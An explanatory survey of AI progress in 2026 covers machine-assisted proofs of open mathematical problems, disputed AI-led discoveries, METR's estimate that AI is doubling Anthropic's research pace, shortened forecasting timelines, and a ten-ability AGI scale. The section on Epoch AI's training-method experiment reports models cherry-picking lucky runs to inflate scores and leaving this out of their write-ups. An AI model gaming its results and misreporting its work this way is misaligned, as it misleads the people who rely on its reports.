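In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Placing the points in a line with gaps of one unit gives *n* − 1 such pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. Erdős did better by shrinking the grid. If neighbouring points are a fifth of a unit apart, each point away from the edge has 12 others exactly one unit away, because 5² + 0² and 3² + 4² both equal 25. That gives about 6*n* pairs. Some larger numbers are sums of two squares in more ways, so a bigger grid can give more pairs per point, but this number grows extremely slowly. Erdős conjectured that no other arrangement could do much better.

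In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture by showing that some arrangements of n points have at least n^(1+δ) pairs one unit apart, for a fixed δ above zero. *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (Sawin, 2026) then showed that δ can be 0.014. At that rate, doubling the number of points multiplies the number of pairs by about 2.02 (2^1.014), whereas Erdős expected the factor to approach 2.

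The model replaced the grid's whole-number coordinates with more elaborate number systems from algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues identify a novel step, which was to let these systems become more complicated as the number of points grows.

People chose the problem, which was one of a collection of Erdős's questions that OpenAI (2026) was using to test the model. OpenAI describes the model as general-purpose. The model produced the mathematical argument in a single attempt. OpenAI's staff checked the argument and used Codex to improve the write-up, and nine outside mathematicians then checked and simplified the argument.

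Thomas Bloom, one of the nine, thinks people missed the construction because it was unlikely that anyone would doubt Erdős, spend a long time on an approach that looked unpromising and also know the right number theory. Tim Gowers, another of the nine, was relieved that the model had found a counterexample, because he thought a proof of the conjecture would have required a major new idea. He also bet that AI would soon solve problems that nobody could dismiss as easier than expected.

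### The Jacobian conjecture

On 20 July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that the Jacobian conjecture was false. The conjecture concerns rules that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length by adding and multiplying. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a rule stretches the space around each point. If it is the same non-zero number everywhere, two different inputs that are close enough together can't give the same output. According to the conjecture, two inputs that are far apart can't either, so the rule can always be reversed.

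The counterexample turns three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*, into three others. Baez (2026) lists three inputs that all give the output (−1/4, 0, 0):

(0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2)

For example, the last number in the output is 2x − x³z − 3x²y, which for the second input is 2 − 13/2 + 9/2 = 0. Readers can check the rest by hand. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao judges that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find the counterexample.

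*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that Akhil Mathew prompted the question and that Claude Fable did work leading to the rule. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* identifies the model as Fable 5, which researchers outside Anthropic were also using that summer. Of the results discussed here, this one is the best evidence about a model that people could use.

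### Navier–Stokes and the models behind closed doors

The Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, are the subject of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a $1 million award. In September OpenAI announced a proof that the equations can break down, with the fluid's speed becoming infinite, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

The Next Web reports that the proof came from an internal model more capable than GPT-6 Astra. Customers who bought access to Astra that month were therefore not getting OpenAI's best model. According to the same report, about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, equivalent to one agent running for roughly a century. OpenAI used Astra to put the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check mathematical arguments.

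According to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning of the method he and Alpöge were using on a related problem. OpenAI denies this.

Public models can lag internal ones by only a short time. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August, describes results by an internal version of Astra, which went on sale the next month. But even a short lag can matter. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen recalls giving GPT-5.5 a problem he had left open in 2016. The model made little progress, but about a month later OpenAI had a proof.

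### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which takes complex numbers as inputs and is closely tied to the prime numbers. The hypothesis is that, apart from the negative even numbers, every input at which the function equals zero has a real part of 1/2. If this is true, the primes are spread along the number line as evenly as they could be.

In August a member of Anthropic's staff asked an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that Claude failed but made progress on a related problem, raising the share of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros known to satisfy the hypothesis from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%.

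On 20 November Alpöge released a full proof that he had found with Claude. The model was again an internal version, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. That proof used a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers, so he replaced it with a chain of transformations. Claude worked out crucial steps, including how long the chain had to be. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end and that he was not yet expert in the parts it had worked out.

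The mathematician Steven Strogatz, quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, compared the expert and the model to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, the proof took months of expert guidance, whereas most of the hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt. The proof is therefore better evidence of what an expert and a model can do together than of what a model can do alone.

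### What a computer can check

Alpöge's proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, far too many for anyone to read. Lean's *kernel*, a small program, checks that every step follows from the axioms or earlier steps, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement by the communities that use the Lean language and its main mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof within a day. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two programs confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof. By contrast, one expert reader had already spent months on a 940-page draft of another proof, which Alessandro Masullo wrote without AI. Within hours of the draft's publication, also on 20 November, other readers were using AI models to find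 problems in it.

Even with machine checking, experts had to confirm that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, though a statement is far easier to read than 17 million lines. A Lean proof may also differ from the written proof it accompanies. Torres describes a study by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen that found such a mismatch in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, so the Lean check there doesn't show that the written argument is correct.

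No program can check how valuable a result is. Bloom asked whether the unit distance proof had taught mathematicians anything new about the problem, and answered "a moderated yes". The proof showed that number theory was more useful in geometry than people had suspected, but it introduced no powerful new geometric tools. Another mathematician could agree that the proof is correct and still value it more or less than Bloom did.

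### The CRISPR-like enzymes

In September, Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes. A computer can confirm that a DNA sequence exists and resembles another, but finding out what the enzymes do takes laboratory work, and their function was unknown as of early October.

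Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, disputed how far the discovery was Claude's own. He told CNN, for its October article *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, that it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. In The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, Anthropic replied that it did not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not see them.

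Both accounts could be true. Anthropic's reply addresses a possible leak of the Copenhagen data, but Mestre mainly suspected human guidance. A full record of the instructions given to the agents would help show how much guidance they had. If biologists had told them which kind of enzyme to look for and where, the agents would deserve credit for a fast and thorough search but less for the idea. The overlap with the Copenhagen work makes the finding less original but more likely to be real.

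### Two research questions without answers to look up

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave each of two agents, both running Claude Opus 4.8 in the OpenClaw harness, the central question of a different unpublished paper. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect a change in the kind of data given to a model that makes predictions from tables. Each agent had about six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and separate computing credits. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as they would submissions to a leading conference.

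They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering. They had reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and run hundreds of experiments, although nine of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction had expected them to get stuck on errors. The agents' first hypotheses were also sensible and resembled the authors' own early ideas.

When experiments failed, the agents struggled to tell whether the idea or the experiment was at fault. They tested ambitious hypotheses on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets and dropped the hypotheses when the results were poor. The agent working on tables rejected six approaches within 14 hours. With about 110 hours left, it settled on arguing that no detector of the kind it had been looking for could work. Co-author Viet Nguyen called this "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts. Both agents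 finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders had already answered the questions their own way and knew that AI had written the papers. The study also didn't test Fable 5 as a researcher. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, most of the same problems appeared.

### Why checking matters for training

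A reliable checker makes even an unreliable model useful. Suppose a model proves a theorem correctly once in 1,000 attempts. In 5,000 attempts, the chance of at least one correct proof is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%, and the checker will find it. Now suppose a model writes good research papers at the same rate, and a judge accepts every good paper but also 5% of the bad ones. Of 5,000 papers, the judge would accept about 5 good ones and 250 bad ones, so only 2% of the accepted papers would be good.

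These numbers are invented, but the same problem affects reinforcement learning. With Lean as the judge, a developer can reward a model for millions of correct proofs without paying anyone to read them. With the error-prone judge, most of the rewards would go to bad papers that it wrongly accepted.

Human judges are not very consistent either. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

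AI reviewers might eventually do better. The reviewing agents in the study never accepted a draft, and they raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could drive quick progress in training. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good. The agents also made poor use of the criticism, mostly adding caveats to weak findings instead of starting again.

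### Is there a growing chasm?

In a November 2026 essay, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think changes in people and organisations will largely determine how fast it affects society. All three worked on the study with Kirgis, so that study does not independently support their view.

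The mathematical results fit the first half of the claim. Each answered a question that people had already posed, and others could tell that the answer was right. People also posed the questions in the two AI research projects, but the agents had to decide what evidence would answer them, and they decided badly. The enzyme search is hard to classify until someone establishes what the enzymes do and how much guidance the agents had.

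Still, the comparison isn't quite fair, because most of the mathematical results came from unreleased models, while Kirgis and colleagues could only use models they had access to. Companies also choose which successes to announce. Daniel Litt, another of the nine mathematicians who examined the unit distance proof, observes that the best autonomous AI mathematics has come from trying whole lists of problems and solving some of them. By contrast, Kirgis and colleagues reported on two questions chosen in advance.

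OpenAI estimates that the tokens needed to find its ten August results cost roughly $2,000 in total at the prices it charged for Sol. That is less than the budget for either of the failed papers, so money doesn't explain the difference.

It is harder to tell whether the gap between mathematics and open-ended research is growing. Progress in mathematics was very fast, with only six months between the unit distance result and the Riemann hypothesis. But nobody has given a series of models the same open-ended research questions and had experts grade the results, so there is no comparable trend for open-ended research. METR's November finding that models design poor tests of AI suggests that the gap remains, but it doesn't show that the gap has widened since the spring.

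The division may not last, either. Gowers guesses that AI will soon reach a high level at building theories and asking interesting questions, which are among the parts of mathematics that are hardest to check.

### What scientists report

Most scientists use AI for parts of their work and do the rest themselves. *AI in Science* (Codreanu et al., September 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they estimated that it saved them nearly seven hours a week, about a sixth of a 40-hour week. People often misjudge how much time a tool saves them, so these estimates may be inaccurate.

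About 41% of respondents said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing and checking. For example, a biologist may get twenty plausible ideas from a model in an afternoon but still need months in the laboratory to test one.

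## AI speeding up AI research at Anthropic

Anthropic's models are probably improving about twice as fast as they did before October 2025, probably mainly because its researchers use AI in their work. METR published this estimate on 5 November 2026, after eleven weeks of access to the company's internal data. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a checkable result.

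Forecasters watch AI research closely because AI that speeds it up could shorten the time to every other threshold. If AI that could do most office jobs were six years away at the old pace, it would be three years away at a constant double pace. If the pace started at double and doubled again after a year, the first year would bring two years' worth of progress and the second year four, so it would take two years. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which automated research compresses many years of progress into months. Whether anything like this will happen is disputed, but *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that some observers already see AI's growing role in the leading companies' research as a sign that full automation is coming. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI is working towards an AI researcher by March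 2028.

### What METR measured

METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic gave them test scores for unreleased models, records of training methods and computing power, counts of code written, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic refused a small number of requests and that METR worked from records without trying the unreleased models itself.

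The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Ho and colleagues' method, on which Epoch AI's index rests, gives each model a capability *C* and each test a difficulty *D*, and assumes that

expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

where σ is the same S-shaped curve that METR uses for time horizons and *α* describes how sharply a test separates strong models from weak ones. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores. Researchers can then plot each model's capability against its date and measure how steeply the line rises. For models that Anthropic never released, the assessment uses the date when most of its employees could start using them.

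METR compared the slope of this line before and after October 2025:

acceleration = points gained per year after October 2025 / points gained per year before

METR estimates the acceleration at 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This means Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at its old pace. For example, an index that had been rising by 10 points a year would have risen by 19.

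The interval covers uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of models, as Brinsa points out. It also doesn't cover the assumed distribution of difficulty among the tasks, which affects the result because the index has no natural unit. Other assumptions gave an acceleration of anywhere from 1.1, which is hardly any, to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well.

Scores from unreleased models make a lasting change more believable. The public models alone could also fit a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview in the spring, with Anthropic otherwise keeping to its old pace. METR also had scores for newer models, which it calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and which Anthropic finished training between July and October. Adding new internal models raised the estimate from the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic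 no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may also be a poor baseline, since METR warns that it may have been unusually slow. In the example above, if a normal pace were 12.5 points a year instead of 10, a rise of 19 points would be an acceleration by a factor of only about 1.5.

Most of the METR staff on the project settled on a broader estimate of about twofold after considering evidence they could not publish. They would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

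| What the figure describes | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Rise of the index since October 2025, compared with before | 1.9 times | 1.5–2.8 |
| The same, under other assumptions about task difficulty | Not given | 1.1–2.9 |
| METR's overall judgement of progress on well-specified tasks | About 2 times | 1.3–3 |
| Staff's reports of their own productivity with AI | About 12 times | Not given |

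### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that more computing power, the most obvious other way for a company to speed up its progress, does not explain the change. Anthropic's training runs may still have been growing, but growth at the same rate as before would support only the old pace of progress.

Other causes probably mattered a great deal in late 2025. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic as saying that it interviewed the people responsible for the jump in ability that came with Mythos Preview, and that they confirmed they had made the advances without significant help from the AI models of the time. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the largest factor in the speed-up.

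By October 2026, METR's staff thought that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration, an estimate they called subjective and very uncertain. Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure. A doubling of the pace adds one extra year of progress per year. If the estimate is right, AI supplies 0.8 of that extra year and other changes supply 0.2. Without AI, the pace would be 1.2 times the old one, so AI makes Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (2 / 1.2), rather than twice as fast.

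AI speeds up AI research at Anthropic mostly by helping people. Anthropic's staff told METR that fully autonomous contributions were still a minor factor, though there were signs that they would soon matter more. Anthropic writes in *When AI builds itself* that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but still lags far behind them in choosing which goals to pursue.

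Under Todd's test, research counts as automated if switching off the AI would slow a laboratory more than dismissing all its human researchers. On METR's figures, switching off the AI would cut the pace from 2 to 1.2, a fall of 40%. Dismissing the researchers would probably slow research far more, because the models still depend on them to choose the direction. Anthropic therefore seems well short of Todd's threshold, even if its progress has doubled.

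### Twelve times as productive, twice as fast

In informal Slack polls answered with emoji reactions, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October. That was double the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express.

Even if those answers were accurate, the company would not progress 12 times as fast. Suppose AI speeds up 55% of the work twelvefold and the remaining 45% not at all. The time needed, compared with before, is

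T = 0.45 + 0.55 / 12 ≈ 0.496

so the whole goes about twice as fast (1 / 0.496 ≈ 2.02). The slow 45% now takes up about nine-tenths of the time. If AI did the other 55% instantly, the speed-up would still be only 2.2. This also explains why a dramatic improvement in the model can make little difference. When AI made the same work only six times as fast, the overall speed-up was already 1.85.

The 55% figure is only illustrative. If AI's contribution is a factor of 1.7, only about 44% of the work would have to go 12 times faster under the same formula. Real research is also messier than a sequence of tasks. An engineer may write an experiment's code in an afternoon and then wait days for a training run, and ten quick experiments may produce nothing useful.

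*My picture of the present in AI* applies the same reasoning to an earlier stage of AI use. It estimates that making engineers 1.6 times as fast speeds up overall progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.2. The gain shrinks because engineering is only part of the labour that goes into better training methods, and those methods also depend on computing power for experiments. Better methods, in turn, account for perhaps 60% to 80% of AI progress, with the rest coming from larger training runs and more data.

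People may also spend the time they save on less valuable work. A researcher told METR that staff used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try many more. Someone who runs 12 experiments in the time one used to take may report being 12 times as productive, even though they presumably ran the most promising experiment first and the last may be one that nobody would have bothered with before.

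The polls may not even be accurate about individual work. METR treats them as very weak evidence, partly because employees put little effort into answering. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a trial it ran in early 2025, in which experienced programmers took 19% longer over their tasks when they could use AI, although they felt faster. AI has improved enormously since then, so the trial is little guide to the size of today's speed-up, but it does show that people can misjudge even whether a tool is helping them.

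METR (2026) had made a similar criticism in May, in a review of Anthropic's February risk report. It found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, wording and coarse answer choices. The slope of the index avoids these problems because any time researchers waste on bad experiments, or on correcting an AI's mistakes, has already delayed the models whose scores go into the index.

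### The redacted evidence

METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the investigators had found most informative. Their agreement allowed Anthropic to redact any non-public information and allowed METR to disclose that there were redactions and whether its conclusions depended on the redacted material. The public version therefore relies heavily on the index, which was only part of the case for a doubling.

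Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and might show other laboratories how to go faster. The second reason is serious if acceleration is dangerous, but it also suits a company that wants to protect its lead.

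The redactions matter most for predictions. METR saw no evidence that a shortage of ideas, computing power or data would stop further progress within 12 months. However, its view of these possible bottlenecks changed several times as new information arrived, and it has little confidence in the conclusion. Outside researchers can't examine the evidence, and they might reach a different conclusion if they could, since METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

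METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with what it had written privately. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97.

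METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The difference between "just below two" and "not yet two" is well within the margin of error. But the public version left out the doubt, which mattered because Anthropic was judging itself against the figure of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

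Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public during the assessment, so it may have had a reason to overstate to investors how much its progress was speeding up. But its estimate was lower than the outside investigators' estimate, and METR had sole control of its own methods and conclusions.

### Can a model invent a training method?

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an October experiment in which Epoch AI asked two models to invent a new post-training method without a researcher to guide them. Post-training is the stage in which developers improve a model that has already learned from a large body of text. The new method was meant to match Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

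Each model received 3,000 GPU-hours of computing, worth thousands of dollars, and had to do everything from coming up with an idea to analysing the results. Epoch AI then measured how much of SDPO's improvement over a strong existing method each model achieved.

GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower and seemed to come from earlier techniques it already knew. When Epoch AI compared scores after similar amounts of training time and excluded gains from breaking the task's rules, the figure fell to 15%. Claude Fable 5's method failed to improve performance.

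Both models made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping scores that were high by chance. In its reasoning, Fable 5 said the repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training). If scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will average about 1.5 points above the mean, even when the method does nothing. Fable 5 mentioned the repeated runs only in passing in its write-up, and Sol did not mention them in its own. Anyone who relied on either write-up would have built on a method that barely worked.

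The models had trouble both coming up with a good idea and making it work. GPT-6 Astra, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, scored highest by partly rebuilding the method from memory. Fable 5.1 tried SDPO but abandoned it after several disappointing experiments. In a separate test, Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, and the model still fell short of the paper's result.

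SDPO is a demanding standard for comparison because Epoch AI chose a method that had already succeeded, and most human research projects never produce anything as good. A fairer test of whether AI can replace a typical researcher would be to give several people the same problem, computing budget and starting code, and count how many came close to SDPO. One task is also a small sample, though Kirgis and colleagues likewise found that agents could do the engineering for a research project but not answer its main question.

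This result is compatible with METR's. Anthropic's researchers can choose a promising idea, have Claude write the code and run the experiments, and discard a result that looks too good. In Epoch AI's test, the model had to do all of this itself, but AI can double a laboratory's pace by taking over only half of its work. The models also differed, since Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were older than the internal models Anthropic's staff were using in October.

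The two findings are compatible, because the doubling doesn't prove that AI researchers are about to replace human ones. By the earlier formula, if AI makes the work it helps with 12 times faster, it must help with 87% of all the work to produce a fivefold speed-up. That leaves little room for people to choose the experiments and check the results, which Epoch AI's models did badly.

### Anthropic's own threshold

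Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling increasingly dangerous models, includes a threshold that applies if the company sees AI accelerating progress or expects it to. After reading METR's report, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed this threshold already, according to the newsletter thezvi. McCandlish promised that the company would soon state its position.

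On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

This wording makes the announcement weaker evidence about present systems than it first appears, because Anthropic did not say that Claude had already doubled the pace of its research. Hiring and other changes unrelated to AI also affect the company's overall rate of progress. The statement is consistent with the estimate that AI alone makes the company about 1.7 times as fast, since a company at that speed could reasonably expect its next models to take it past a factor of two.

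The announcement deserves more weight as a forecast. Anthropic knows more about its next models than outsiders do, and admitting that it has met a safety threshold is not obviously good for business. But the policy is meant to give early warning, so a careful company should declare the threshold met before it is sure.

### The AI Futures Project moves its dates

On the same day, the AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Every forecaster in the update now thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the forecaster who expected it soonest gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

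The group had already been moving its forecasts earlier, though for a lesser milestone, the "Automated Coder". This is AI so useful for programming that a leading company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using it. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group changed its dates only slightly in its next update, in the summer. The large move came five days after METR's report, and the group's main evidence for it was the estimate that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic.

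The uncertainty in METR's estimate therefore carries over to the forecast. If AI able to replace the best researchers was three years away in November 2026 at the old pace, it would arrive in early 2029 at 1.3 times that pace, in spring 2028 at twice the pace, and in November 2027 at three times the pace. This is only an illustration, because the group's earlier forecasts already allowed for some acceleration. But it shows that a steady doubling might not bring the date into 2027, and that the speed-up may also have to grow.

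It could well do so, because METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and it notes that the index has sometimes understated improvements in real use. thezvi reports that Todd reached similar dates by extrapolating Anthropic's internal data on how much of its research AI does. On that trend, Claude would be leading the research by mid-2027 and might be close to doing all of it by the end of that year.

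These extrapolations assume that progress on tasks with checkable results will carry over to research without them. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* objects that most of the evidence for imminent self-improvement comes from narrow, checkable tasks. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's index is also biased toward such tasks. A laboratory could keep doubling its speed at them while its models remained poor at judging which experiments are worth running. The best human researchers would then be harder to replace than the trend suggests.

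The objection weakens the forecast much more than it weakens METR's estimate. Anthropic's progress can double while people still choose the experiments, but AI can't replace the best researchers until it can choose experiments well. For the forecast to come true, models would have to go in little more than a year from achieving 15% of one published method's gain to inventing methods as good as those of the best researchers. Progress of that size has happened before. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to over 60% within six months. Owen and Bye plan to repeat their experiment with more methods and newer models, which should show fairly soon whether models' ability to invent methods is improving as quickly.

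## Scoring general intelligence across ten abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues devised a scale on which 100% means AGI. They gave GPT-4, a 2023 model, 27% and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, 57%. Games, freelance projects and mathematical proofs all require several abilities at once, so when a system fails, it is often unclear which ability it lacks. Hendrycks and colleagues test ten abilities separately and then add up the results.

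### Ten abilities from the psychology of intelligence

The abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which underlies most modern human intelligence tests. Psychologists developed it from a century of factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few abilities that could explain why people's scores on many tests rise and fall together. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as working memory in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities, such as remembering a string of digits, at the bottom.

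Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities and gave each 10% of the total score. In people, on-the-spot reasoning strongly predicts performance on other mental tests, which might justify giving it more weight. The researchers kept the weights equal because the same may not be true of AI, though they accept that other weights would be reasonable.

Psychologists already give many of the tests to people. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, the test-taker works out which shape completes a pattern. An AI system earns nothing if it does worse than the average person, half marks if it falls between the 50th and 90th percentiles, and full marks above that. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the system has to discover an unstated rule for sorting cards from feedback on its choices, and notice when the rule changes. Other tests target weaknesses typical of AI. For example, a system working without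 internet search earns credit for not making things up if it invents answers to fewer than 5% of the factual questions in a quiz called SimpleQA.

Pass marks like this make the score coarse, so a model that cut its rate of invented answers from 40% to 6% would gain no points. There is also no official exam. Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks that anyone can set and mark using the best tests available, so two examiners could give the same model different scores.

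| Ability (10 points each) | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Define a positive externality | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Complete a pattern of shapes | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Answer questions about a film just shown | 2 | 4 |
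| Long-term memory storage | Recall a story from an earlier session | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid invented facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognise a shape after rotation | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech in a noisy room | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | React to a signal; copy text quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage, failing every part. The examiner has to start a new session and switch off outside tools so that the system can't just reread the conversation. In one test, the system reads a 3,000-word story and answers questions about it after "48 hours' worth of experiences". In others, it has to remember that the user has changed jobs, or use a cipher that it learned days earlier. An assistant with this profile could learn a firm's filing rules in one session and lose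 them by the next, unless something outside the model had stored them.

GPT-5 also lost six points each on working memory and memory retrieval, so the three kinds of memory account for 22 of the 43 points it lost.

The 57% is more than a year old and shouldn't be taken as the score of today's systems. Still, some of the biggest advances since then would hardly change it. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics, so a newer model couldn't earn extra points for helping to prove the Riemann hypothesis. GPT-5 failed the card-sorting test, which Hendrycks and colleagues relate to ARC-AGI-3. GPT-6 Astra's success in the ARC-AGI-3 games suggests that it would pass, but the test is worth only one point. Newer models could gain more in vision, hearing and speed, where GPT-5 lost a total of 17 points.

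### Three ways to average the same scores

Adding up the points lets strengths hide gaps. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise this and recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a different kind of average instead. For scores *s₁* to *s₁₀*, the generalised mean is

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

The exponent *p* determines how far a strong ability can make up for a weak one. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average, or arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. When *p* is −1, the formula gives the harmonic mean, and as *p* falls further, the result approaches the lowest score.

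Suppose a system scores 90% on nine abilities and 5% on long-term memory storage. Its three means are

arithmetic: (9 × 90 + 5) / 10 = 81.5%

geometric: (90⁹ × 5)^(1/10) ≈ 67.4%

harmonic: 10 / (9/90 + 1/5) ≈ 33.3%

The choice of mean also affects which improvements look worthwhile.

| Mean | Original score | Memory rises from 5% to 10% | The other nine rise from 90% to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.5% | 82.0% | 90.5% |
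| Geometric | 67.4% | 72.2% | 74.1% |
| Harmonic | 33.3% | 50.0% | 34.5% |

The arithmetic mean measures total breadth, so a point gained in any ability counts the same. That suits an employer who can avoid giving the system jobs that need memory. The geometric mean is based on the product of the scores, so halving any one of them lowers the result by about 7%, however high or low it was. The harmonic mean works like average speed on a journey with ten equal stages, where one very slow stage can greatly lower the average. Doubling the weak score would raise this mean by half, but perfecting the nine strong ones would barely change it. It suits work that needs every ability in turn, such as managing a client's accounts for a year.

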